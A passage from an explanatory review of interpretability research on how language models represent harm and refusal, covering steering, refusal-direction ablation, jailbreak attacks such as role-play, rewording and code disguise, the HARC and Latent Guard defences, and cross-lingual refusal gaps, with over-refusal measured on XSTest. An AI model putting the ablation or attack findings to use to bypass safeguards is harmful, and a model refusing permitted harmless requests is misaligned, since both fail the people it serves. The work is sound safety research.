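At the final token of the instruction, the exceptions grouped by harm: accepted harmful requests lay closer to the harmful cluster, and refused harmless requests lay closer to the harmless one. At the end of the prompt, they grouped by behaviour instead, so accepted harmful requests lay near accepted harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues also checked the other template tokens and the last few tokens before the template. Both kinds of exception grouped by harm in every model only at the final token of the instruction.

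The harmless requests that were refused are the more informative exceptions. A model presumably refuses them because they sound dangerous, so a reading that responded only to alarming words should have grouped them with the harmful requests. This partly answers the worry that a harm direction mostly tracks register.

The clusters alone can't rule out another explanation for the result at the later token, which the researchers raise themselves. Both tokens may encode harm, with the model's assessment changing between the first and the second. An accepted harmful request would then lie near the harmless ones because the model now wrongly classifies it as harmless.

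### The reply-inversion task

Zhao and colleagues computed a harm direction at the end of the instruction, from harmful and harmless requests, and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt, from refused and accepted ones. In Llama 2 the cosine between the two is only about 0.1, according to their slides. Yet adding either direction to a harmless request makes the model refuse it. If a steered model refuses to give a cake recipe, the refusal alone doesn't show whether the model now sees the request as dangerous or was pushed directly into refusing.

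The *reply-inversion task* separates these cases by making "No" the right answer for harmless requests. The experimenters describe what the user wants, such as to make a cake, and ask the model whether the request could cause harm. The model must answer "Certainly" if the request could and "No" if it couldn't. The experimenters then steer the model and check whether its answer changes.

| What the user wants | Answer without steering | After steering along the harm direction | After adding the refusal direction |
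|---|---|---|---|
| To make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| To make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The harm direction produces refusals in an ordinary chat and "Certainly" here. The natural explanation is that it changes the model's assessment of the request, and the model then gives whichever answer fits that assessment. A direction that only promoted negative words could not produce both responses.

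In the bomb example, adding the refusal direction makes the model answer that the request could not cause harm, the opposite of what we would expect if the direction increased the model's sense of danger. The direction seems to make words of refusal more likely whatever the question is.

A reader on the forum LessWrong pointed out that this creates a problem for the name "refusal direction". Answering "No" to a question is not declining to answer it, so the direction had arguably failed to cause a refusal. In the comments on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers largely accepted the point. They described the name as functional and said the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting refusal words directly. They also expected that without the forced choice, the model would sometimes ignore the question and decline.

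If the refusal direction pushes the model towards "No", that push could hide a change in how the model assesses the cake, so a "No" on the cake question doesn't show that the assessment stayed the same. The evidence that the harm direction changes the model's judgements is much better than the evidence that the refusal direction doesn't change them.

Attempts to replicate the causal effect of harm directions have had mixed results. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that steering along a harm direction flipped 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's replies. In Llama-3.1-8B, it flipped 23% at first, but in a stricter test that compared it with random directions of matched size, it flipped none and moved replies slightly the wrong way. The causal claim has support in several models, but the effect probably depends on the model and the steering strength.

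### Training a model to accept harmful requests

If models represent harm separately from refusal, training could change one without the other. Zhao and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions. The models went from refusing these instructions to accepting them, but their representation of harm at the end of the instruction stayed "largely unchanged".

This is perhaps unsurprising, because fine-tuning changes a model only as far as needed to make the example answers more likely, and a model can write a compliant answer while still representing what the request was for. Safety training likewise teaches a model to refuse from example refusals, and the model need not link those refusals to everything it represents about harm. Orgad and colleagues' pruning is consistent with this, since it removed most harmful writing but left the recognition of harm mostly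 intact.

Zhao and colleagues used this separation to build a detector, Latent Guard, which classifies a request by the cluster its activation falls into at the end of the instruction. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate model of 8 billion parameters trained to flag unsafe text. On persuasive prompts that had got past Qwen2's refusals, Latent Guard classified 75% correctly and Llama Guard 3 classified 17.8% correctly. Qwen2's activations therefore contained much of the information needed to refuse those prompts, even though it complied. Latent Guard still missed a quarter of them, so it is not a complete safeguard.

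### Moral content through training

Reblitz-Richardson's study bears on where the model's representation of harm comes from and whether it is part of something broader. The study followed OLMo-3-7B through 25 checkpoints, from early pretraining to the finished chat model. For each of three datasets of moral situations, it computed the difference in means between morally loaded and morally neutral text. These three directions span what Reblitz-Richardson calls the *moral subspace*.

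The representation forms early in pretraining. After 1,000 steps, its cosine similarity with the version at the end of pretraining was already 0.869, and this later rose to 0.999. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated the representation by about 40 degrees, lowering its cosine similarity with the pretrained version to 0.757. That figure was still 0.757 after preference optimization and never exceeded 0.759 during reinforcement learning. Safety training seems to have rotated an existing representation during supervised fine-tuning and changed it little afterward.

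Refusal developed differently, with only a weak precursor in the pretrained model. Reblitz-Richardson computed a refusal direction at the last template token in the chat model, and a matching direction in the pretrained model, which had not yet had any refusal training. Reblitz-Richardson describes the contrast in one place as refused against accepted requests and in another as harmful against harmless ones. The cosine between the two directions was 0.155, about twice the 95th percentile for random directions drawn to match the spread of the activations (0.070). Over 13 checkpoints late in pretraining, the precursor settled into its own final form without moving closer to the chat model's refusal direction, and the cosine between them stayed between 0.139 and 0.155. Noisy estimates can't explain the low cosine, because repeated estimates of each direction from half the prompts agreed almost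 perfectly.

Reblitz-Richardson's comparison of this 0.155 with the moral subspace's 0.999 is not quite fair, because the 0.999 is between two stages of pretraining, whereas the 0.155 is between the pretrained model and the chat model. The moral subspace's figure between the pretrained and chat models is 0.757. The contrast is still there, at roughly 40 degrees against 81, but it is smaller.

The study also makes a strong claim when it says that pretraining builds "moral comprehension". In one example pair, a driver stops to help a fallen cyclist in the moral version and waits for a traffic light in the neutral one. A direction built from such pairs separates text with moral content from text without it, which is not the same as telling right from wrong. A probe reached 100% accuracy on moral content at every checkpoint, so its accuracy can't show whether the model's grasp of that content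 improved.

### What refusal depends on in OLMo-3

The chat model may have a broad representation of moral content and a newer mechanism for refusing. Reblitz-Richardson's main experiment tests how much of that representation affects the refusal mechanism.

The experiment uses pairs of requests with similar wording but opposite moral standing, such as asking for help embezzling from an employer and asking for help keeping the employer's books honestly. The experimenter runs the model on both, then patches activations from one run into the other at the point where the model forms its decision. This may change two measurements, the projection on the refusal direction and the projection on a *judgement direction*, which separates moments before an approving verdict from moments before a disapproving one.

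Next comes a restricted version of the same patch. Let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be the activations from the two runs, and let $P_k$ keep only the part of a vector that lies along the first $k$ directions of moral content. Then

$$x' = x_A + P_k\,(x_B - x_A), \qquad R(k) = \frac{\text{change caused by the restricted patch}}{\text{change caused by the full patch}}$$

$R(k)$ is 1 if those $k$ directions carry everything in the patch that matters for the projection, and 0 if they carry none of it. Raising $k$ from 1 to 16 shows whether additional moral content makes a difference.

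| Moral directions patched ($k$) | Share of the effect on judgement | Share of the effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Patching more directions that represent moral content keeps increasing the effect on the model's judgement, but the effect on refusal levels off after three directions. Patching a single harm direction reproduces 0.33 of the effect on refusal, about as much as patching any set of moral-content directions. Patching random directions reproduces almost none of it.

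Across the first 23 pairs, the full patch moved the refusal projection by 0.0833. Patching only the three-dimensional moral subspace moved it by 0.0282 (34% of the full effect), and patching only the harm direction moved it by 0.0261 (31%). So nearly all the moral content that affects refusal could be harm. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the harm direction from the moral subspace and patched the rest, the projection still moved by 0.0133, but the experiment could not reliably detect an effect that small.

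Patching everything *outside* the moral subspace moved refusal by 0.0636, or 76% of the full effect. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal responds to harm and to little else that the model knows about morality. The results don't fully support the claim about harm, because one harm direction accounts for only about a third of the effect and the experiment doesn't identify the rest. The remainder could come from aspects of harm that a single direction misses, or from leftover differences in wording between the paired requests. If it comes from wording, much of what drives refusal in OLMo-3 would have little to do with harm.

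### How far the result extends

The experiment is small, with 42 pairs pooled from an original run of 23 and a repeat of 19. The refusal curve flattened in both runs, but the study's one direct estimate of the gap between judgement and refusal, 0.21, has a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39. Reblitz-Richardson calculates that resolving the gap would take about 140 pairs. At sixteen directions, the interval for refusal runs from 0.13 to 0.41, well below the 0.66 for judgement, so the difference in shape is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

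OLMo-3 is also an awkward model for studying refusal, because it seldom refuses requests of this kind. In a test that made the user's purpose steadily worse while keeping the wording similar, it refused only about 17% of the worst requests. The patching results therefore concern a projection, and there are few actual refusals to check it against.

The projection doesn't always track behaviour. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from the model's weights, refusals fell from 25% to zero, and accuracy on moral judgements hardly changed (75% to 73%). On a different set of 100 harmful requests, removing the direction from the activations at one layer instead raised refusals from 62 to 78. The model newly refused 33 requests and newly answered 17. In the same test, removing the judgement direction caused 12 new refusals and no new compliance, whereas removing random directions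 changed nothing. This suggests that moral judgement influences refusal, although the judgement direction may simply lie close to something else that controls refusal.

The study's geometric evidence for separation is weaker than it looks. At the token where OLMo-3 commits to an answer, the refusal and judgement directions have a cosine of 0.10, which Reblitz-Richardson reads as active separation. But the activations at that token vary along only about 15 effective dimensions, and in 15 dimensions roughly three in ten pairs of random directions would be at least that close to perpendicular. The cosine shows no sign of a link between the two directions, but it isn't evidence that the model actively separates them.

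Other models don't clearly follow OLMo-3. In Llama-3.1-8B, the moral directions reproduced 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgement, so refusal in this model draws on moral content about as broadly as judgement does. A single harm direction reproduced 0.59. Removing Llama's refusal direction also cut its moral judgement accuracy from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions left it at about 75%. Qwen2.5-7B fell in between, with 0.54 for the moral directions and 0.38 for harm alone, on only 19 pairs. The evidence for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, is only correlational. While the model reasons, its refusal direction is more similar to the harm direction (cosine 0.49) than to the rest of the moral subspace (0.13).

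### Training harm and refusal to move together

If models often represent harm without refusing, one remedy is to strengthen the connection between the two. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tries this. It first measures activations in Llama-3.1-8B during successful attacks of three kinds, which cast the model as a character, reword the request in more innocent terms, or disguise it as code. Its harm and refusal directions are computed from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts and differ only in the token at which the activations are taken. The two directions are close together in the middle layers and nearly perpendicular in the late ones, so whether harm and refusal are "separate" depends partly on the layer.

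The attacks had different effects in the late layers. Role-play left the harm projection high and lowered the refusal projection, much as Zhao and colleagues had found for some attacks. The code disguise left both projections near the level of harmless prompts. Rewriting pushed the harm projection below that level but raised the refusal projection, and the model still complied. This fits Chua and colleagues' claim that attacks suppress one direction or the other before the answer begins, but contradicts their stronger claim that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction at that stage. Evidently, a high projection on the refusal direction isn't always enough to produce a refusal.

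The harm signal returned once the model started to answer. Over the first 32 tokens of the response, the signal for the role-play and rewriting attacks was similar to that for ordinary harmful requests, and the signal for the code disguise was moderate. By then the context included the model's own harmful text, which may be easier to recognise as harmful than the disguised request.

The training method sets a target for each projection separately. For a harmful prompt, with $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ as the cosines of the activations with the two directions and $m$ as a chosen margin, the penalty is

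$$L_h = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

Suppose $m$ is 0.3 and a prompt has a harm reading of 0.4 but a refusal reading of 0.1. The harm term is zero and the refusal term is 0.2, so training pushes up only the refusal reading. For harmless prompts, the penalty applies to any reading above zero. Chua and colleagues apply the same penalties to the first 32 tokens of the response. They also train the model on refusal texts and penalise changes to its answers on harmless prompts. No term makes refusal depend directly on the harm reading. The two readings move together because the method trains both to be high on harmful prompts and low on harmless ones.

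They compared the result with the original models and with plain fine-tuning on the same data. Attack success is averaged over four attacks. The next column gives refusals on XSTest, a set of prompts that tests for exaggerated caution.

| Model | Attack success | Harmless requests refused | General ability (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 43.0% | 10.9% | 0.668 |
| Llama, plain fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% | 0.647 |
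| Llama, HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 0.670 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, original | 63.2% | 9.1% | 0.714 |
| Qwen, plain fine-tuning | 25.7% | 33.9% | 0.630 |
| Qwen, HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 0.717 |

Plain fine-tuning accounts for about 80% of the gain in robustness in Llama and 75% in Qwen. It differs more from HARC in how it affects responses to harmless requests. Plain fine-tuning made the models refuse far more of these requests, while HARC made them refuse fewer than before. Some other methods stopped attacks more often than HARC, but with one of them, RepBend, Llama refused 88% of the harmless requests and Qwen refused all of them.

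It's hard to say how much of the drop in needless refusals comes from the two directions, because plain fine-tuning also lacked the penalty for changing answers to harmless prompts. That penalty alone could explain part of the drop.

HARC lowered the code disguise's success rate only from 35% to 29% in Llama and from 42% to 34% in Qwen, while the success rates of the other three attacks each fell to 14% or less. Chua and colleagues explain that HARC strengthens a harm signal already present in the model and can't create one. In a larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the code disguise's success rate fell further, from 69% to 24%. But someone with access to the weights can undo the training with about 160 harmful examples, and the researchers didn't test attacks designed with knowledge of the method.

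### A thin gate, or the right input?

One interpretation of these results is that models have a broad, stable understanding of harm and morality, and safety training adds a small refusal mechanism that uses little of it. That would explain why fine-tuning can reverse refusals without changing how the model represents harm, and why models sometimes comply with requests that they internally represent as harmful. The results of *Refuse without Refusal* also fit this interpretation. The paper splits training refusals into a stock apology and a reason, and identifies the apology as a cause of false refusals because it leads models to rely on surface cues such as "shoot" or "blow up". Training on the reasons alone reduced false refusals while keeping safety comparable.

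Alternatively, refusal may correctly depend on only the relevant part of moral content. Most moral content is no reason to refuse a request. The driver who helps the fallen cyclist scores as moral content in OLMo-3, and so presumably would a question about forgiving a friend or a summary of a novel about betrayal. A model that refused more often as moral content in general increased would be annoying to use and no safer. On this view, the flat refusal curve in OLMo-3 is roughly what we should want.

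Narrowness alone therefore seems a poor criticism. Llama-3.1-8B's refusals draw on broad moral content, yet 43% of the attacks in Chua and colleagues' tests succeeded before they retrained it. Their training tied refusal more closely to harm, without trying to involve the rest of the moral subspace, and both attack success and needless refusals fell. This training should not have worked so well if refusal had been failing because it left out most of morality.

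But to use its representation of harm properly, a model would also need that representation to affect refusal reliably, and often it doesn't. Zhao and colleagues found undisguised harmful requests that the model accepted even though their representations at the end of the instruction lay with the harmful cluster. OLMo-3 answered most of the worst requests in Reblitz-Richardson's test. The thin-gate reading is right about this weakness, even if it is wrong about where the weakness comes from.

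The evidence is less convincing that the model's underlying understanding of harm is stable. The harm reading survived fine-tuning and role-play, but Chua and colleagues nearly erased it at the prompt by disguising requests as code. Changing the refusal mechanism wouldn't help much with a request that the model never registers as harmful.

GPT-OSS-20B fits the image of a gate even less well, because its decision can still change while it reasons. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted an argument into its reasoning that a harmless request was dangerous, the model refused in all 7 cases. When the inserted argument said that a harmful request was acceptable, the model complied in 6 of 10 cases, and in 5 of 10 on a repeat. Reasoning can help a model use more of what it knows when deciding whether to refuse, but it also allows a false argument to change the decision.

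## Do refusal and harm keep the same representation across languages?

Translating a request changes nearly all of its tokens but keeps most of its meaning, so it is a demanding test of whether a representation depends on wording.

### One refusal direction for many languages

Wang and colleagues built the PolyRefuse dataset by machine-translating harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages. They tested models on 572 harmful prompts in each language, translated the answers into English, and used an automatic classifier to label each as a refusal or as compliance. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that each of three models complied with before any intervention.

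| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| French | 2.3 | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Spanish | 2.4 | 8.7 | 2.6 |
| Italian | 2.6 | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Dutch | 3.0 | 16.1 | 1.7 |
| German | 3.5 | 13.5 | 1.4 |
| Russian | 3.8 | 9.6 | 2.6 |
| Arabic | 6.1 | 16.3 | 3.8 |
| Polish | 9.1 | 12.4 | 2.4 |
| Thai | 10.0 | 21.0 | 4.5 |
| Chinese | 11.9 | 14.9 | 3.1 |
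| Japanese | 25.0 | 22.2 | 5.4 |
| Korean | 29.2 | 23.4 | 7.9 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 | 74.0 | 56.6 |

Yoruba is a clear outlier. But Llama also complied with at least a quarter of the requests in Japanese and Korean, which have plenty of text online, so the amount of available text can't be the only factor.

Wang and colleagues then computed a refusal direction from harmful and harmless English prompts and ablated it while the models processed the other languages. Compliance with harmful prompts rose in every language, including Yoruba, where Gemma's rose from 57% to 87%. Directions learned from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well, bringing compliance close to or above 90% in the other languages, but directions learned from Yoruba prompts transferred poorly. Removing the English direction lowered Llama's score on a general knowledge test only from 68.5% to 68.0%, so general damage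 to the model doesn't explain the lost refusals.

Adding the English direction had the opposite effect. Gemma stopped complying altogether in most languages, but in Yoruba its compliance fell only from 58% to 28%.

Their explanation is that the refusal directions of different languages are nearly parallel around the layers where they have the most effect, so one language's direction works in another. But outside English, harmful and harmless prompts are less cleanly separated along those directions, and the harmful prompts that the models complied with lay between the two clusters. On this account, a harmful request in a weaker language moves the activations toward refusal, but not far enough to make the model refuse.

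To measure the separation, Wang and colleagues used the silhouette score. If $a$ is a prompt's average distance to prompts of its own kind and $b$ its average distance to prompts of the other kind, the score is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

averaged over all prompts. Tight, distant clusters score close to 1, and overlapping ones close to 0. English had the highest score in all three models, as the explanation requires. Yoruba is the problem. In Llama it scored 0.32, higher than German at 0.22, although the model complied with far more harmful prompts in Yoruba. Yoruba also outscored German in Qwen, and had the lowest score only in Gemma. Wang and colleagues attribute this to unusually compact Yoruba clusters. That may be right, but it means that the score doesn't explain the most striking failure in their data.

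### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only language in PolyRefuse with very scarce digital resources, so its poor transfer may have been specific to Yoruba. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik, and repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-14B. Before any intervention, the model complied with 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

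With baselines this high, raw compliance rates after ablation are misleading. If someone ablates a useless direction in Tajik, the model still complies with 92% of the prompts, which looks like successful transfer. Ivanova therefore divides the change in compliance by the largest increase that was possible:

$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

Take the English direction in Bashkir. Ablating it raised compliance from 0.879 to 0.977, so

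$$\Delta = \frac{0.977 - 0.879}{1 - 0.879} = \frac{0.098}{0.121} \approx 0.81$$

The ablation raised compliance in Bashkir by only 10 percentage points, compared with 75 in Belarusian, but it eliminated about four fifths of the refusals in Bashkir. The table shows the results of applying the formula to Ivanova's compliance rates for all sixteen combinations.

| Direction learned in | English prompts | Belarusian prompts | Bashkir prompts | Tajik prompts |
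|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Belarusian | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Bashkir | 0.0 | 0.3 | −1.3 | −0.9 |
| Tajik | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Refusal directions transfer asymmetrically between languages. The English direction controls most refusals in all four languages, while the Bashkir direction has no effect in English and little in Belarusian. Removing the Bashkir direction even made the model refuse more often in Bashkir, with compliance falling from 87.9% to 72.2%.

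Removing the Tajik direction eliminated about 63% of refusals in Belarusian and raised compliance in English from 4.9% to 33.2%. Ivanova's conclusion that the Bashkir and Tajik directions don't reliably change refusal in any language tested is therefore too strong for Tajik. The figures for Bashkir and Tajik prompts are also uncertain because the model initially refused only about 69 and 46 of them, respectively, out of 572. Ivanova's 95% interval for Bashkir compliance after removing the Belarusian direction corresponds to a normalised effect between about −0.1 and 0.35, so the true effect could easily be zero rather than the estimated 0.1.

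The asymmetry may come as much from the method as from the languages. The procedure from Wang and colleagues discards harmful prompts that the model shows no sign of refusing, then picks the candidate direction whose removal most reduces refusal. In a language where the model hardly ever refuses, few prompts remain after the first step, and there is little refusal to reduce in the second. A poor direction from Bashkir prompts is therefore weak evidence that the model has a separate refusal mechanism for Bashkir. The success of the English direction suggests that the few refusals in Bashkir mostly use the same mechanism as those in English.

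Making the model refuse was harder than stopping it from refusing. When Ivanova added the English direction, compliance fell to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik.

### Near-perpendicular directions that still transfer

At layer 30, where Ivanova extracted the English direction, only the Belarusian direction is close to it. The Bashkir direction has a cosine of about −0.01 with the English one. Removing the English direction still eliminated most Bashkir refusals, a transfer one would not expect from the geometry alone.

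Depth is probably part of the answer. Bashkir's harmful–harmless difference lines up best with the English direction at about layers 35 to 40, and Tajik's at about layers 20 to 25. The procedure removes a direction at every layer, so it can affect a language whose signal lines up with English at a different layer, which a single-layer comparison would miss.

The silhouette scores in this model follow behaviour better than those in the smaller models did: 0.356 for English, 0.169 for Belarusian, 0.085 for Yoruba, 0.065 for Tajik and 0.046 for Bashkir. But a score close to zero doesn't mean that the model confuses harmful and harmless prompts. Distances in the formula include every dimension, and most dimensions have nothing to do with harm. Suppose that prompts scatter equally in 100 dimensions and that the two averages lie five standard deviations apart along one of them. The typical squared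 distance is 200 within a cluster and 225 between clusters, which gives

$$s \approx 1 - \sqrt{\frac{200}{225}} \approx 0.06$$

The score for Tajik is about the same. Yet a probe along the right direction would have an AUROC above 0.999. A direct test is needed to find out whether harm remains readable in these languages.

### Is the harm still readable?

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, ran such a test in 23 languages with the same three models as Wang and colleagues. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web text. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in the ten best-represented languages and 43.9% in the six least represented (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba).

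They then computed a harm direction from the ten well-represented languages and used it to score prompts in the others. It still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most languages, including some where the model rarely refused. But the scores were lower overall in the weaker languages, and such a shift can prevent refusals without changing the ranking. Suppose harmful prompts in English score 5 on average and harmless ones 1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the model refuses prompts that score above 3. It refuses 98% of the harmful prompts. If every score is 2.5 lower in another language, the AUROC is still 0.998, but the model refuses only 31% of the harmful prompts.

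Aziz and colleagues used this to repair refusal. They trained a small classifier on activations in the well-represented languages and set its threshold with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language. When the classifier flagged a prompt, they added the harm direction, and otherwise they removed it. Average refusal of harmful prompts in the six weakest languages rose to 67.2%, with 12.7% of harmless prompts refused. In Gemma, the classifier had missed the harmful prompt in 94% of the remaining failures. In Qwen, it had flagged the prompt in 68% of them, but the model complied even with the harm direction added. The claim in the paper's title therefore fits Qwen better than Gemma.

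The harmless prompts in this test were ordinary Alpaca instructions, which differ from harmful requests in much besides harm. Balani and Panda (2026) show in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* that these other differences matter. They trained probes on English activations and applied them to nine other languages, first using harmful requests and Alpaca instructions. Prompt length alone separated those two sets with an AUROC of 0.69. They then used XSTest, whose harmless prompts resemble dangerous ones, and the AUROC for length fell to 0.53. One passage describes the 200 harmful XSTest prompts as safe, apparently by mistake, since XSTest pairs safe prompts with unsafe counterparts.

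| Language (Qwen2.5-7B) | AUROC, ordinary harmless prompts | AUROC, harmless lookalikes |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Chinese | 0.999 | 0.964 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

Aya-Expanse-8B, a model from a different family, gave nearly the same pattern. In Swahili and Telugu, the probe still did much better than guessing. In Amharic, its 95% interval of 0.496 to 0.601 includes chance.

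Translation could explain some of this drop. Balani and Panda checked the translations by translating the prompts back into English, and Telugu did as well as Vietnamese and Arabic, where the AUROC hardly fell. This check is reasonable, but lookalike prompts are unusually easy to mistranslate. "How do I kill a Python process?" is harmless only if the translation keeps the computing sense of "kill". A literal translation could lose that sense, and the same system could still translate it back to "kill". Tokenization could also contribute. Qwen needs about eight tokens per English word in Telugu and one in Chinese, and the AUROC tended to fall more in languages that need more tokens. With only nine languages, the researchers couldn't separate the effect of tokenization from that of scarce training text.

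*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* reports an even sharper difference between languages. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) had native speakers correct machine translations into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, then compared each language's harmful–harmless difference with the English one at layer 16. In Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5, the cosines ranged from −0.15 to 0.14, except for Swahili in Llama, at 0.46. Rewriting the prompts with local cultural references had little effect. They conclude that these languages don't share a universal representation of harm. However, the cosines come from a single layer, and Ivanova's results show how a signal can align elsewhere. Results from probes trained on English prompts were more mixed and varied by layer. In Mistral, for example, the probes gave Swahili prompts a raised probability of being unsafe, although the cosine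 was negative. Oppong and colleagues also estimated that the models would begin a standard refusal only about 1% of the time, but that estimate misses refusals in an unexpected language. They made no interventions, and they acknowledge that splitting words into many tokens may distort the activations before the models process harm.

A cosine near zero for Amharic fits poorly with the high AUROCs that Aziz and colleagues report. Most likely, the models keep some information about harm in their weakest languages, but much of the apparent separation between harmful and ordinary instructions comes from differences in topic, length and tone.

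### Shared detection and late refusal

If a model detects harm in a similar way across languages, the difference in behaviour must arise later. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) looked for where it arises in Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model for English and the major languages of India. Sarvam-30B is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which most layers contain 128 small networks, called experts, and send each token through six of them. They used prompts in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, and paired every harmful prompt with a closely matched harmless one, which makes their results less exposed to the problem of easy harmless prompts.

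In the middle of the network, the model's activations carry less information about the input language. Against a chance level of 17%, a probe for the language was 99.6% accurate at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at the last layer. At layer 11, the harm direction was nearly the same across languages, with cosines of about 0.95 among the Indian languages and 0.90 between them and English. But the signal was weaker outside English by about a third or more, since the harmful and harmless averages lay 37.4 units apart in English and only 22 to 25 in the other languages.

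Kompella and Mahajan derived a refusal direction by comparing activations from answers that refused with those from answers that complied, at the point where the model gives its verdict. This direction was almost perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, which is consistent with the separation of harm and refusal in other models. The activations for refusing and complying answers differed most in the final layers.

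Interventions linked the harm direction to refusal. Adding it in a single pass at layer 10 made refusal words more likely at that layer, but the effect disappeared before the output. When the researchers added it at every generated token, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests in Indian languages that it had previously complied with, but only 4% of harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same size made it refuse about 13% of the harmful requests. In this model, detected harm seems to lead to refusal gradually, as the model writes its reasoning. That reasoning was mostly in the Latin alphabet even when the prompt was not, which may be one reason the representations are so similar across languages.

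The unevenness appears in which experts the model uses. For each language, Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts in each layer whose use correlated most with harm. At layer 11, English shared five to seven of its ten with each Indian language. By the last layer it shared at most two, no more than expected by chance. This could explain how shared detection leads to unequal refusal, but nobody has tested it by rerouting tokens. The same pattern appeared in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which complied with 28% of harmful requests in the Indian languages and 7% in English. The researchers ran that model without a reasoning trace, so the finding that refusal builds during reasoning comes from Sarvam-30B alone.

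### Evidence from neurons and features

Refusal also seems to be partly shared across languages at the level of neurons and their connections. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, identified neurons important for refusal in each language and kept those that also mattered in English, fewer than 0.3% of the total. Disabling them in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B raised the success rate of attacks in other languages by 6 to 12 percentage points, while disabling random neurons raised it by at most about 1.4 points. Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, studied connections between neurons in neighbouring layers and found that models refused more reliably in languages that shared more of these connections with English.

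Studies of sparse autoencoder features find the sharing in similar layers. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, identified the five features most predictive of harmful answers and the five most predictive of harmless ones, in each of eight languages and at every layer of three models. Overlap between languages was low in the early layers and rose sharply in the middle ones. It stayed high in Qwen's late layers but not in Llama's. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) also reports that features for toxic text overlap most in the middle layers and between related languages.

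English had the least overlap with other languages in the late layers of all three models, which is surprising given how well English refusal directions transfer. The methods may measure different things. Upadhyaya and Sikdar chose features by whether the model's answer was harmful, and five features per language can miss a shared direction spread thinly over many features. Some of their features also encoded the language itself. When they replaced Vietnamese harm features in Qwen with Chinese ones and suppressed the Vietnamese harmless features, the share of output lines in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points.

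A forum post describes a more drastic failure in Gemma-2-2B, where one feature predicts refusal in English but compliance in Japanese. If this were common, features identified in English would be useless in other languages. But the post is weak evidence. The English correlation had a p-value of 0.014, which more than 200 of 16,000 features would reach by chance. The plot meant to show that the problem is widespread included only features that were not significant in the other language, so it couldn't have shown features that stayed stable across languages. A language model also judged refusals from only the first 30 tokens of each answer, and a polite Japanese refusal may not be clear by then. The post reports no intervention on the feature, so the feature may not influence refusal in either language.

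### Which kinds of sharing hold

The answer depends on how reliably a model refuses in a language to begin with.

| Sense of "shared" | Languages in which the model usually refuses | Languages in which it usually complies |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Yes, directions are nearly parallel | Disputed for Yoruba; near-perpendicular to English at the usual layer for Bashkir |
| Readability | Yes, even against harmless lookalikes | Yes against ordinary prompts; weak against lookalikes, and near chance in Amharic |
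| Causal role | Yes, whichever language supplies the direction | English direction removes most refusals but only partly induces them; directions learned in these languages work unreliably |
| Behaviour | Roughly, with gaps such as Korean in Llama | No |

These groups depend on the model. In the tests by Aziz and colleagues, Gemma refused 86% of harmful prompts in Swahili and 73% in Amharic, while Qwen refused 23% and 4%. Tamil and Malayalam share a harm direction with English in Sarvam-30B, a model built for Indian languages, but they may not in a model trained on little text in either language.

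The causal role extends furthest, since the English refusal direction affected refusals in every language that Wang and colleagues or Ivanova tried. Because this holds even in languages where a model rarely refuses, it is a poor guide to safety in a new language. In Tajik, removing the direction can eliminate the few refusals a model makes, which shows that those refusals depend on it, but even with the direction intact the model fails to refuse 92% of harmful requests.

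## Do rewording, encoding or images change how harm is represented?

A model may refuse less often in Tajik or Yoruba partly because it handles those languages poorly. That explanation mostly doesn't apply when a request is reworded in a language the model handles well.

### Refusals of reworded requests

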